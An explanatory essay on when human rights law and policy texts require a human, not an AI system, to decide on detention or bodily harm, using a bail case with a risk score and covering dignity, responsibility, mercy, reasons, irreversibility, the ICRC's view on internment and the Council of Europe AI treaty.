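# Human decision-making where AI affects physical integrity or liberty, and human-centred AI based on fundamental rights

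## The rights at stake and the ways a human can take part

A human decision requirement is a rule that a human, not an artificial intelligence (AI) system, must make a given kind of decision. Governments, humanitarian organisations and ethics bodies press for such rules mostly where a decision can deprive someone of their freedom, health or life. Many of them also ask for "human-centred" AI, roughly meaning AI that serves people and respects their rights. Both demands rest on human rights law that is decades older than the technology and already protected people against injury and confinement when only humans could make such decisions.

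Suppose police run a still from a shop's security camera through a face-recognition system. The system returns a man's photograph as a likely match, and officers arrest him. The next morning, a judge has his file, which includes a second system's recommendation to detain him and a risk score, an estimate of how likely police are to arrest him again if he goes free before his trial. Police rearrested 30 of every 100 people whom courts released with that score, but nobody can tell from the score whether this man would be one of them.

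### Liberty and physical integrity in the legal texts

The more obvious risk is to the man's liberty. Deprivation of liberty means confinement that a person is not free to leave. Article 6 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's binding list of rights, protects against it. So do Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and larger, and Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 35* (2014), an authoritative reading of Article 9, defines liberty of person as "freedom from confinement of the body, not a general freedom of action".

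The Committee's examples of deprivation of liberty include police custody, prison, house arrest, involuntary hospitalisation and confinement to one area of an airport. Solitary confinement counts as a further deprivation for someone already in prison. Someone who goes voluntarily to a police station to help with an inquiry, and knows they are free to leave, is not deprived of liberty.

If the judge sent the man home with an electronic tag and a curfew, it would be less clear whether he had been deprived of his liberty. Amnesty International, commenting on a draft of the Committee's guidance, quoted the usual test, under which deprivation of liberty differs from mere restriction in "degree or intensity" and not in nature. The Committee lists house arrest as a deprivation of liberty and cites British control orders with curfews of up to 16 hours.

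Physical integrity is a person's interest in keeping their body free from harm and from interference that neither they nor the law permits. Article 3 of the Charter gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity", and in medicine it requires free and informed consent. The official explanation, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reprints in *Article 3*, cites a 2001 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that such a right was already part of Union law.

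The Convention protects physical integrity through Article 2 (life), Article 3 (torture and inhuman or degrading treatment) and Article 8 (private life), although no article has that name. The European Court of Human Rights has long read Article 8 as covering a person's physical integrity. The Covenant protects "security of person", which the Committee explains as freedom from injury to body and mind, in or out of detention. For the man in the case, this means that officers who used more force than the arrest required would have violated his rights even if he had been the right person to arrest.

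### Which of these rights can give way

The ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute, so no emergency or public benefit can justify a breach. The right to life is nearly absolute, though the European Court of Human Rights' *The European Convention on Human Rights* classes it as fully so. Article 2 permits force that is absolutely necessary, for instance to defend someone from unlawful violence, and the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* notes a further exception for deaths from lawful acts of war.

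Article 5 of the Convention allows people to be deprived of their liberty only in listed cases, such as arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence, and the Strasbourg court treats the list as complete and reads it narrowly. The Covenant has no such list but forbids "arbitrary" detention. The Committee counts injustice, unpredictability and disproportion as forms of arbitrariness, so a detention can comply with national law and still breach the Covenant. Custody before trial must be reasonable and necessary in all the circumstances, and anyone detained can ask a court to review whether the detention is lawful.

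The right to physical integrity can also be limited, although the layout of the EU Charter may suggest otherwise. The Charter places this right (Article 3) under "Dignity", alongside Article 1, which calls human dignity "inviolable", and places liberty under "Freedoms". When an interference with the body stops short of inhuman or degrading treatment, the Strasbourg court judges it under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and tests whether it is proportionate. The interference must have a legal basis that people can find and whose effects they can foresee, pursue a legitimate aim, and meet a pressing social need by the least restrictive means. In 2021 the court used this reasoning to accept Czech penalties for parents who refused routine childhood vaccinations.

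Human rights law therefore entitles the man to a lawful ground for his detention, a justification that fits his circumstances, and access to a court, but not necessarily to release. The Charter may add little for him, since it binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, as the European Commission's *Know your rights* explains. The Convention does not have this limit. Both sides of the dispute about AI can accept that states sometimes detain people rightly, and disagree only about who, or what, may determine that the conditions are met in this man's case.

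### Two meanings of "human autonomy"

People who write about AI use "human autonomy" for two things that don't always occur together. The first is a person's capacity to set their own aims and make their own choices. The Council of Europe uses this sense when it describes autonomy as self-determination, and adds that people should have control over the use and impact of AI in their own lives. The European Parliament (2017) used the word the same way in its resolution on robotics, calling for designs that preserve the "autonomy and self-determination of the individual", especially in care and in medical devices.

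The other is human control over the machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, asks for "human control and judgement" in decisions with serious consequences for people's lives. The humans who exercise that control are commanders and officials. Usually they are not the people who bear the consequences, a point that *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* builds into its analysis: it treats human overseers as components of a decision process that acts upon somebody else. (A system's own "autonomy" is a further usage again. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for officials, defines it as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement.)

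Suppose the judge reads the score, hears the prosecutor and signs a detention order. She has complete control over the machine, since the software recommended and she decided. The detained man has little control over his own life, just as if the software had made the decision. Even if she released him, his freedom would still depend on her choice. He gains some control through a statement of the reasons against him, a lawyer, a chance to contest the photograph, and an appeal. A legal system could grant these protections against a machine's decision or deny them before a human judge.

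A defender of the human judge can reply that those safeguards are worth little without a person who might change her mind in response. That seems right, but on that argument the judge is a means to the man's autonomy, and she serves it only if she actually listens.

Less human control over a device can also make a person freer. Reda (2017), then a Member of the European Parliament, wrote about medical implants whose users depend on the software inside them to live "autonomously, self-determinedly, and in dignity". No doctor approves each pulse of a pacemaker, yet a patient who chose to have one gains control over their life. The Greens, in a position paper that Reda summarised, proposed that the wearer should own the whole device and be able to alter its inner workings. Requiring an official's approval for each adjustment would increase human control but make the patient less free.

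### How much of the decision is human

The man's hearing could take at least four forms. In an automated decision, the system orders his detention if the score crosses a threshold, and the jail keeps him. With decision support, the judge receives the score as advice, alongside the police file and the defence's arguments, and writes her own decision. Under an approval rule, the system drafts the detention order, which takes effect only when she signs it. Under supervision, the order takes effect automatically unless a duty judge stops it within perhaps two hours.

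A judge signs the order whether an AI system supports her decision or drafts the order for her approval. With support, she still has to decide what should happen to the person concerned, but when she is given a draft, she may be inclined to check only whether anything is wrong with it.

European courts are towards the human end of this range. The Council of Europe's handbook reports 160 AI-integrated systems in use or being tested in the justice systems of Europe and other participating countries, but no known fully automated decision-making without human supervision in Europe. It also reports that judges there very rarely use predictive tools in criminal trials; risk scores in bail hearings are mainly an American practice.

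Automated decisions are harder to distinguish from decision support than the names suggest. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, divides systems into those that replace human decisions and those that support them. But in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws heavily on it. By the same logic, whatever a court's rules called the score, a court that detained practically everyone with the man's score would be making automated decisions.

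### Necessary links and people who can intervene

The usual terms, humans "in the loop" and "on the loop", mean different things in different disciplines. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead proposes classifying human roles by their causal effect on decisions. A role is constitutive, like a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without the human's contribution. It is corrective, like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, change or override them.

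On the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level five acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these two levels.

If a detention order needs a judge's signature and she falls ill, there is no order until she signs, whereas if she only has a veto, the order stands and the man stays in jail. Because the law expects the state to justify a detention, and does not expect the prisoner to justify his release, there is a decent case for requiring a signature, so that official inaction favours liberty. The judge's decision also needs a time limit, because a man waiting in a police cell for someone to review his file is already detained. For that reason, both the Convention and the Covenant require the authorities to bring a criminal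 suspect promptly before a judge or a similar officer.

Timing also matters for the corrective role, which Baum and Laux divide into synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory modes. The duty judge with two hours can still change what happens to this man, because the synchronous mode is the only one that can alter a particular decision before it takes effect. An auditor who reviews last month's orders works asynchronously, and can get the system fixed for later defendants but cannot undo the weeks he has already spent in detention. In the anticipatory mode, a court administration might set limits beforehand, such as barring the system from recommending detention for shoplifting, and review them as results come in.

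Whether a human made the decision depends on which steps count as part of it. An officer had to choose to arrest the man, so the arrest could not have happened without a human. But the face-recognition system had already selected his photograph from the database, and no officer looked at the others. A rule that requires only that a human make the arrest would not cover that selection.

A person can be a required step in a decision without overseeing the AI system. If a judge signs every draft unread, for example, each decision still needs her signature, but she is not exercising oversight. Baum and Laux hold that a human overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. They conclude that a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. This is convincing as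 a conceptual point, but experiments are needed to establish how often real approvers are perfunctory. The standard approvers would have to meet is "meaningful human involvement", which means review by a person with the information, time, independence and authority to reach a different result.

It is harder for a human to reason independently of an AI system in some settings than in others. In Baum and Laux's example, a judge with a risk score reasons separately from the system because she could in principle reach her judgment without it. They contrast her with a surgeon whose display overlays AI-generated tissue boundaries on the patient's body. The surgeon must act for the operation to proceed, but sees the risk zones only through the system and so has much less to check it against.

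### What triggers the demand for a human

Lawmakers often list physical integrity and personal liberty together. Article 2 of the German Basic Law protects life, physical integrity and freedom of the person, and allows interference only under a law. Section 7 of the Finnish constitution also groups these rights. Neither provision concerns AI. A United Nations report on technology in the administration of justice does include liberty and security, along with freedom from torture, among the rights that badly made digital tools can endanger, but listing these rights does not establish who should make the decisions that affect them.

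AI texts that require a human decision on the basis of physical integrity and liberty together are very hard to find. The closest ones tend to cover only one of the two. The position paper that Reda summarised reserves the decision "to harm or kill a human being" for a well-trained human operator. That rule would cover a police robot's use of a stun gun but would still let software decide whether to detain someone. *Outsourcing humanity* (Hackett and Comninos, 2025) sets out the ICRC's view that humans must make the legal determinations about detention in armed conflict. It connects this with the humane treatment of detainees, including medical care, and so comes closer than most to covering both interests, though only in wartime.

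Most texts cover injury and confinement through broader or different wording, and that wording determines whether the man in the case is entitled to any human involvement. On autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2022) objects to replacing human decisions about "life and death" with machine processes. According to the European Greens' *Prohibition of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the European Parliament's 2022 resolution demands human control over "lethal" AI weapons. Neither wording covers him, though the ICRC's broader phrase about serious consequences for people's lives would if it applied outside armed conflict.

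The test in data protection law is whether a solely automated decision has "legal or similarly significant" effects, in the wording of *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, guidance from the UK's data regulator, the ICO. Detention plainly has a legal effect, and so does the refusal of a welfare payment. The test therefore covers far more than decisions affecting physical integrity or liberty.

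UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI calls for humans to make the final determination when a decision's impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, or when life and death are at stake. An amputation is clearly irreversible. Pre-trial detention is harder to classify, because a court can release the detainee but cannot restore the time already spent in custody.

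## The view that only a human may decide

On one view, only a human may decide to detain, injure or forcibly treat somebody, however good the software becomes. Much of the moral basis for this view comes from the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission.

The members start from the word "autonomy", which they put in inverted commas whenever they apply it to a machine. They write that in philosophy it means the capacity of human persons to make laws for themselves. They hold that only human beings have autonomy in this sense, so no machine, however sophisticated, can have the moral standing or the dignity of a person.

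The Group argues that because human rights rest on dignity, "meaningful human intervention and participation must be possible" in matters that concern human beings. A factory may automate production, but nobody should manage people or decide about them as if they were objects or data, even where the technology would allow it. The Group adds that nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine, and it understands responsibility broadly, to include causation, the duty to account for one's actions, liability for damage, praise and blame, and the duties of a social role. The claim seems too strong for causation, since a robot can cause an injury just as a landslide can, but it is plausible for most of the rest.

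Machines' lack of autonomy does not by itself rule out letting them make decisions about people. Traffic lights also lack autonomy, and nobody considers it insulting to be stopped by one. The Group needs another reason to treat decisions about liberty and the body differently.

The statement is also less strict than it sounds, because it requires only that human participation be "possible" and lets people choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions" to machines. In a bail court, though, officials would make that choice, and the defendant would have no say in it.

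### A human in every case, or a human to appeal to

Supporters of requiring a human decision may want a human to make every decision, or may only want people to be able to ask a human to reconsider the machine's decision. In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), the international lawyer Shany traces the idea to a 1978 French law that banned sole reliance on automated processing for certain decisions about human conduct. Later European law turned the ban into a right to opt out and, in some cases, a right to have a human step in so that the person affected can contest the result. Shany found that laws around the world still differ on whether to impose a ban, allow an opt-out or grant a right of appeal.

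Under a ban on automated decisions, a judge decides whether to jail the man awaiting his hearing. With an opt-out, he gets a judge only if he knows to ask for one, and with a right of appeal he may have to wait in jail until a judge hears his case. *Human Review of Automated Decision*, which concerns decisions that draw on people's mental health data, favours human review after the fact. But it warns that this does not endorse the systems themselves, some of which may need to be changed or stopped beforehand.

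### Dignity

1. Every person has a worth that objects and data lack, and public authorities must respect it.
2. An authority that lets a system settle whether to confine or injure someone treats that person as an object or a set of data.
3. So a human must make the decision.

Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, reports in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that some judges accept a version of this argument. They think only a human finding of guilt can guarantee a criminal defendant's dignity. Shany finds a similar idea among lawmakers, who object to systems that replace human beings with their "data shadows".

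If the argument is sound, it applies in every case. Suppose the system jails the man on Friday night, and on Monday a judge considers everything afresh and agrees that he should be in jail. On this view, the state still wronged him over the weekend, and a right of appeal would not have prevented that. The European Group on Ethics asks only that human participation be "possible", which a right of appeal would satisfy, so it asks for less than its own argument supports. The argument depends on the claim that a machine can wrong someone even when it reaches the right answer, which philosophers dispute.

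### Responsibility

1. Someone must answer for every decision to detain or injure a person.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. Nobody can fairly answer for a decision in which they had no part.
4. So a human must take part in every such decision.

The conclusion depends on the claim about fairness, which people who give this argument often leave out. Without that claim, the minister who approved a system could answer for everything it did. *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), a European Parliament resolution on policing and criminal courts, insists that liability rest with "a natural or legal person". A company is a legal person, so that demand alone doesn't require a human to have decided anything.

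The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which grew out of consultations with citizens, experts, officials and industry, states that only human beings can be responsible for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations. It also states that when a reliable system causes harm in its intended use, it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. Together these principles could leave nobody to blame when a well-tested system jails the wrong man, whereas a judge who made the same decision would be responsible for the harm and could answer for it.

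The human who decides also needs a real chance to refuse. The European Group on Ethics asks whether humans will end up as "moral 'crumple zones'", present only to absorb liability. On its own, the responsibility argument supports having an identifiable person or office answer for every decision. It supports requiring a human decision in every case only if the person who answers must also have been able to decide that case differently. Many institutions don't require this, and ministers, for example, routinely answer for decisions by officials they have never met.

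### The individual case, and mercy

1. A system judges people by features that its designers chose or by patterns in past cases.
2. Something else may matter most in a particular case, and sometimes the right response is mercy, to which nobody is entitled.
3. Only a human can recognise such a case and respond to it.
4. So a human must consider each case.

Satterthwaite argues that a judge who rules as an AI system would is limited by what the system has encountered before, whereas justice sometimes requires departing from the usual approach. The European Parliament makes a related point about predictive policing, which it says can find correlations but cannot establish causes or reliably predict what an individual will do. The man's risk score does not show that he is his mother's only carer, or that he has just moved away from the friends he used to get into trouble with.

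The Pope also appeals to mercy. In Universitas' 2026 *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, he warns against fully delegating sensitive decisions to systems that do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". His examples are employment, credit, public services and reputation, but his warning applies at least as well to imprisonment.

This is probably the best argument for having a human in every case. Nobody can tell which files contain the unusual fact until someone has read them, and a detainee may not know which fact would have helped him. Mercy alone requires only that a prisoner have a human to ask, and because pardons usually come after the sentence, that human need not be the one who sentenced him.

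The weak point of this view is the claim that only a human can recognise the exceptional case. In 2021 the Parliament wrote that no program could yet match human flexibility in tasks that require an understanding of context or critical analysis. That was reasonable then, but current language models can read a whole case file and point out what is odd about it. An argument based on what machines cannot do gets weaker as they improve. An argument based on mercy is safer, because it is not clear that a system forgives anyone when it produces a lighter sentence.

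### A hearing and reasons

1. An authority that confines or injures someone owes that person a hearing and reasons.
2. A hearing needs a listener who can understand the person and change their mind in response.
3. The reasons must be the ones on which the decision-maker acted.
4. A machine cannot listen in this way or act on reasons.
5. So a human must hear the person and decide.

Pakistan's Supreme Court, in a 2025 judgment that Satterthwaite quotes, tied the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Other judges told her that AI cannot reason and therefore cannot give a reasoned decision. That form of the objection is much weaker now that AI systems write fluent reasons for almost anything. A better version is that those reasons may have little to do with what produced the system's output.

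The Montréal Declaration is more permissive. It allows AI systems to make decisions that affect a person's life, but requires a justification in "the same form as the justification we would demand of a human". If a system could meet that standard, a human would no longer be needed to give reasons, though one might still be needed to listen to the person affected.

Judges can also lose the habit of giving their own reasons for their decisions. Satterthwaite cites UNESCO's concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. A judge with this bias may give reasons only for departing from the system's output.

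Lawyers disagree about whether existing human rights law already includes a right to a human decision. Shany thought it hard to derive one from established rights such as due process, and expected it to emerge as a new right. Satterthwaite holds that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal already requires access to a human judge. If she is right, states cannot make exceptions, because the UN Human Rights Committee treats the right to such a tribunal as absolute. Her reading seems more natural for courts, since the rules on judicial independence guard against threats and inducements, and so assume a judge who could give in to them. But it does not cover decisions by police officers, psychiatrists or prison managers, so Shany's new right would still be necessary for those.

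A prompt hearing before a human who decides afresh would provide most of what this argument requires, even if a human did not make the first decision. The police already arrest people before any judge has heard them. *Human Review of Automated Decision* describes a similar arrangement in the European Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems, under which a competent court must hear the case if the person asks for review.

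### Irreversibility

1. Every decision-maker makes mistakes.
2. No appeal can give back a life, a limb or months spent in a cell.
3. So someone must check such decisions before they take effect.
4. Only a human can make that check properly.
5. So a human must approve each such decision in advance.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) relies on this argument in its rule on irreversible decisions. An appeal against such a decision comes too late by definition, so the argument calls for a human to make every irreversible decision, but only those. It gives little reason to oppose an automatic curfew that a court could lift the next day.

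The claim that only a human can properly check a machine's decisions needs evidence. A second system might check the first, or the authorities might wait instead. Experiments are needed to show whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors.

People waiting for a human decision also lose time that nobody can give back. About a third of the world's prisoners are in pre-trial detention, according to Satterthwaite. She describes a Nigerian organisation, Citizens' Gavel, that wants prosecutors to scan paper case files so that an AI system trained on Nigerian law can draft an opinion on whether pre-trial release is possible. It aims to cut the time between arrest and release from months to days. Someone worried about irreversible harm should welcome that, and should worry much more about automating detention than about automating release.

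### Officials who already apply fixed rules

Human officials often decide mechanically too. In England and Wales, an adult convicted of murder gets a life sentence whatever the judge thinks of the offender. If the law can leave a judge no choice of sentence, it is not obvious why a computer could not pass it.

Defenders of human decisions can reply that a fixed sentence leaves more for people to decide than it seems to. A prosecutor has to choose a murder charge over manslaughter, a jury has to find that the defendant committed murder, and the judge still sets the minimum term. Legislators also chose the rule in public, and voters can press them to repeal it. By contrast, a risk score may count a man's address against him because a model found a pattern in old arrests, without anyone having decided that his address should matter.

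Some defenders will also condemn fixed sentences, for the same reason they condemn automated ones. Anyone who takes seriously the Parliament's demand for case-by-case decisions should probably do the same.

The reply is convincing against a risk score but less so against software that applies a published rule exactly, such as a program that calculates a prisoner's release date from the sentence and the days already served. Few people would insist that a human do that calculation, so long as a prisoner who thinks the date is wrong can have a person check it.

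### What three texts require

The Montréal Declaration, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Parliament's resolution are not binding. All three call for humans to make certain decisions, but they cover different decisions and allow different exceptions.

| Text | Decisions covered | Requirement | Qualifier | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration | Those affecting a person's life, quality of life or reputation | "the final decision must be taken by a human being" | "where time and circumstance permit"; none for a decision to kill | Ethical guidance, open to revision |
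| UNESCO | Those that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death | "final human determination should apply" | "As a rule", in a separate sentence on life and death | Recommendation that states apply "on a voluntary basis" |
| European Parliament | Those with "legal or similar effect" in policing and the courts | The decision "always needs to be taken by a human" | None | Resolution, not legislation |

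The Montréal Declaration's qualifier about time and circumstance could exempt many decisions or very few. There is no time to consult anyone when a car is about to crash, but a bail court with enough judges nearly always has time. The word "circumstance" is more worrying, because a government could count its own shortage of judges as a circumstance. Under the Declaration, however, the human's decision should also be "free and informed", a phrase familiar from medical consent, and a judge who signs orders without reading them would not meet that standard.

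UNESCO's 2021 text is less strict than the Declaration. It accepts that people may cede control to AI systems "in limited contexts", provided that humans make that choice and keep ultimate responsibility. Even its rule on life and death uses "should" where the Declaration uses "must", and the phrase "as a rule" implies exceptions that UNESCO does not list. The text may still have more diplomatic weight than the Declaration, since UNESCO's member states adopted it at their General Conference.

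The European Parliament passed the strictest of the three texts, a resolution, by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. It covers liberty and physical integrity in separate paragraphs, with different rules. Because arrest and detention have legal effects, the resolution requires that a human always decide on them. It also states that no AI system in policing or the courts should be "enabled to harm the physical integrity of human beings". Read literally, this goes beyond requiring a human decision, since it would rule out an armed police robot even with an officer's approval.

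The resolution also calls for a ban on using AI to propose judicial decisions. In the man's case, this would remove the recommendation to detain him from the judge's file. It is less clear whether the resolution would also exclude his risk score, because the Parliament's objection to predicting individual behaviour mentions law enforcement authorities but not judges. Satterthwaite recommends that predictive analytics never be a basis for prosecution or detention, so the score could not be used to justify detaining him. Her recommendations, like the resolution, are non-binding.

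Satterthwaite gives a reason for banning AI proposals even when a human still decides: tools that only assist a judge are extremely hard to distinguish from tools that interfere with her decision. A mere summary of the evidence can lead a judge to disregard whatever it leaves out.

### Detention in wartime

The ICRC's position on armed conflict is stricter than these texts in some respects and looser in others. Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the ICRC, set it out in November 2025. They cover the whole course of a detention, from choosing whom to intern, through running the camp, to review and release. Internment here means confinement for security reasons without a criminal charge.

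Their main reason for leaving legal determinations to humans is a form of the responsibility argument. The law of armed conflict places its obligations on humans, and on the states or armed groups they represent, even when an AI system has recommended what to do. By itself, this argument does not show that humans must make the determinations, because a commander who handed internment decisions over to a machine would still be bound by the law.

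The specific rules on internment matter more. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, a state may intern protected people on its own territory only if its security makes this absolutely necessary, and in occupied territory only for imperative reasons of security. It must decide each case individually. An algorithm that flagged every man of fighting age from a certain village would therefore not meet this requirement, however well it predicted attacks.

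Internees may also challenge their internment, and to do so they need to know the reasons for it. Hackett and Comninos describe a double black box, in which the detaining officer may not understand why the system picked someone out, and the authorities may then withhold what they do know on grounds of military secrecy. They also connect reasons with humane treatment, citing the legal scholar Jelena Pejic's observation that people who don't know why they are detained suffer acute psychological stress. They conclude that a system which cannot give internees meaningful information about the reasons is unlikely to comply with the law. That would exclude many opaque systems, but not one that could provide this information.

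The requirement of humane treatment also applies to daily life in the camp. Detainees have rights to health care and to contact with their families, and Hackett and Comninos insist that no algorithm may filter out a cry of pain or a request to call home as background noise. They want guards to have regular, meaningful contact with detainees, partly because that is how guards learn what is going on. Prisoners of war must also have extensive freedom of movement within the camp. Software designed for a high-security prison might deny them this freedom even if it worked as intended.

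Within these limits, the ICRC accepts that AI systems may generate recommendations to inform a human's decision, improve services for detainees and help manage the movement of people around a camp. The European Parliament would allow judges less help in peacetime, as it wants to ban AI from proposing judicial decisions.

The ICRC's acceptance is conditional on states training guards to use the systems and repeating their legal reviews whenever a tool is used for a new purpose or in a different kind of conflict. Hackett and Comninos also suggest "shadow" tests, in which a system runs during a real operation but its outputs are not used in any decision, even as advice. Experts later compare the outputs with what happened, and the state can then adjust, adopt or discard the system without having risked any detainee's rights.

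## The view that AI must be built on fundamental rights

Other lawyers and lawmakers consider the person a decision affects before asking who should make it. They want governments and companies to design, buy and use AI in ways that respect people's existing rights. Requiring a human decision may be one way to do that. Clear laws, access to a lawyer, a statement of reasons or an appeal may also help. European policy documents call AI that meets this standard "human-centric", which means the same as "human-centred".

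### How "human-centred" came to mean rights

Designers used the term "human-centred" before lawmakers did, to describe products that suit the people who use them. In a bail court, the user is the judge and not the defendant. Software with a clear screen and a score that fits easily into the judge's work could therefore be human-centred in the designers' sense and still help to jail defendants for no good reason.

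In policy, "human-centred AI" has a wider meaning. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, set up by the European Commission, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines described a human-centric approach as one that keeps human values central by ensuring respect for fundamental rights, including those in the EU Charter. They treated human dignity as the common foundation of these rights, as the European Group on Ethics had a year earlier. They derived four principles from the rights, namely respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which roughly means that people can find out what a system does and why. The guidelines were voluntary and did not address what the law already required.

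In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the legal affairs committee called the experts' principles a good starting point but said they could not guarantee anyone effective protection. It thought common principles would work only if lawmakers put them into law and named someone to check compliance.

The committee also wanted AI to "serve people and not replace or decide for them". It probably meant this as an aspiration rather than a literal ban on all automated decisions about people, because in the same draft it asks for redress against decisions "made by artificial intelligence" and for impartial human review of claims that an algorithmic system has violated somebody's rights.

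The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, kept only part of this. Under Article 1, the Act has two aims: to encourage the use of AI that is "human-centric and trustworthy", and to give people's health, safety and fundamental rights strong protection. One of its introductory recitals repeats the Parliament's aim of increasing human well-being but omits the line about AI not deciding for people. The Act never defines "human-centric", and uses the word partly to promote AI, as the Parliament's committee had when it predicted that a values-based framework would give European business a "unique competitive advantage".

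### The Framework Convention on AI

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. The convention is the first international treaty on AI and human rights. Article 7 requires each state to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" wherever people develop or use AI systems.

The term "human-centric" appears in the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, but not in the treaty itself. The report may help readers understand the treaty but is not binding. According to the report, human-centric regulation means that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points" or weaken their control over their own lives. It also means that no one should present AI as human in a way that interferes with dignity. An example might be a court giving its bail software a name and a face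 in judicial robes.

The treaty does not require a human to make any particular decision. Article 8 requires "oversight", but the explanatory report counts laws, audits, certification and regulators as oversight, and only encourages states to include human oversight.

Article 14 is more useful to the man awaiting his hearing, because it requires states to ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by an AI system. A ban on automated decisions would not help him if the judge reads his risk score and then writes her own order, since that decision is not automated. But the score may well have substantially informed her order, and in that case he should be told enough about the score to contest the order.

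The treaty has less force than its title suggests. It is not intended to create new human rights, and a state can comply by keeping its existing laws. Under the explanatory report, even guidance that is not legally binding counts as a "measure".

The treaty has not entered into force either. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

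Each party may also choose how to deal with private companies, except those acting on a public authority's behalf, which the treaty always covers. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies in full. The EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The company that sold the court its risk score could therefore face different duties in different countries.

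#### National security and defence

A state need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all, so it would not apply to an internment camp that an army runs in wartime. It does cover ordinary policing, including the investigation of threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. For example, the treaty would apply if the police searched for the man's face because they suspected him of shoplifting, but it might not if they suspected him of spying.

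Critics can fairly object that governments have a motive to describe doubtful systems as security matters. The explanatory report states that activities under the exemption must still comply with international human rights law, so they need a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. This answers the objection well in Europe, where a suspected spy can still challenge his detention at the European Court of Human Rights. It is a weaker answer for Canada, Japan or the United States, which are outside that court's jurisdiction.

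### What a right adds to a principle

The company behind the risk score could sincerely endorse "respect for human autonomy", appoint an ethics board and still refuse to tell the man how the score works. He could complain, but no court would order the company to follow its principle.

His right to liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights differs in four ways. It belongs to him, so he can invoke it himself. It binds the state, so he knows whom to hold responsible. Judges have a legal test for deciding whether the state has breached it. If they find a breach, a court can order his release, and Article 5 entitles him to compensation.

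The company is a harder case, because the European Convention binds states and not firms. The Council of Europe's handbook on AI relies on "positive obligations", which are duties to act to protect people. A state may have to regulate the firms that supply its courts, prevent foreseeable harm and investigate when something goes wrong. The man would then bring his case against the state for failing to do this. This approach applies to the company only indirectly, which is one reason supporters of this view also want laws that put duties directly on developers.

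### Testing the risk score

The risk score engages the man's right to private life, because producing it meant collecting facts about him and using them to predict his behaviour. It therefore has to pass the same proportionality test as the Czech vaccination penalties. Detaining him also requires a ground on Article 5's closed list, but judges applying that article ask similar questions about whether custody is justified.

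The test begins with the legal basis. A public law must permit such scores, and a contract between the court and a software company does not qualify. The law must also be clear enough for people to foresee how a score might affect them. If it merely permits judges to consider "relevant information", and the company keeps its formula secret, the man has a good argument that nobody could have foreseen that his address would count against him.

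The authorities also need a legitimate aim. Preventing crime is one, and few scores would fail this requirement. But the aim must be the actual reason for using the score. A court that adopted the score to get through its hearings faster could not justify a detention on that ground.

Necessity is harder to show. Suppose courts jailed 100 people with this score for 60 days each, and that all 30 expected rearrests would otherwise have happened within that time. Jail would then take 6,000 days to prevent 30 rearrests, or 200 days for each, and 70 of the 100 people would not have been rearrested anyway. Now suppose that an electronic tag and a curfew would have cut the rearrests to 20. Jail would then prevent only 20 more rearrests than the tag and curfew, at 300 days each. Necessity depends on this second comparison, because the state must use the least restrictive means that is sufficient.

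The rearrest rate could also make the state's case look weaker than it is. It covers only people whom courts released, and judges may have detained the most dangerous people with the same score.

In *Clooth v. Belgium* (1991), the Strasbourg court accepted that a danger of further offences can justify detention before trial, but only if the danger is plausible and detention is appropriate given the case and the person's history and personality. A statistic about 100 other people is weak evidence of this man's personality, so the judge would have to connect it with something in his file.

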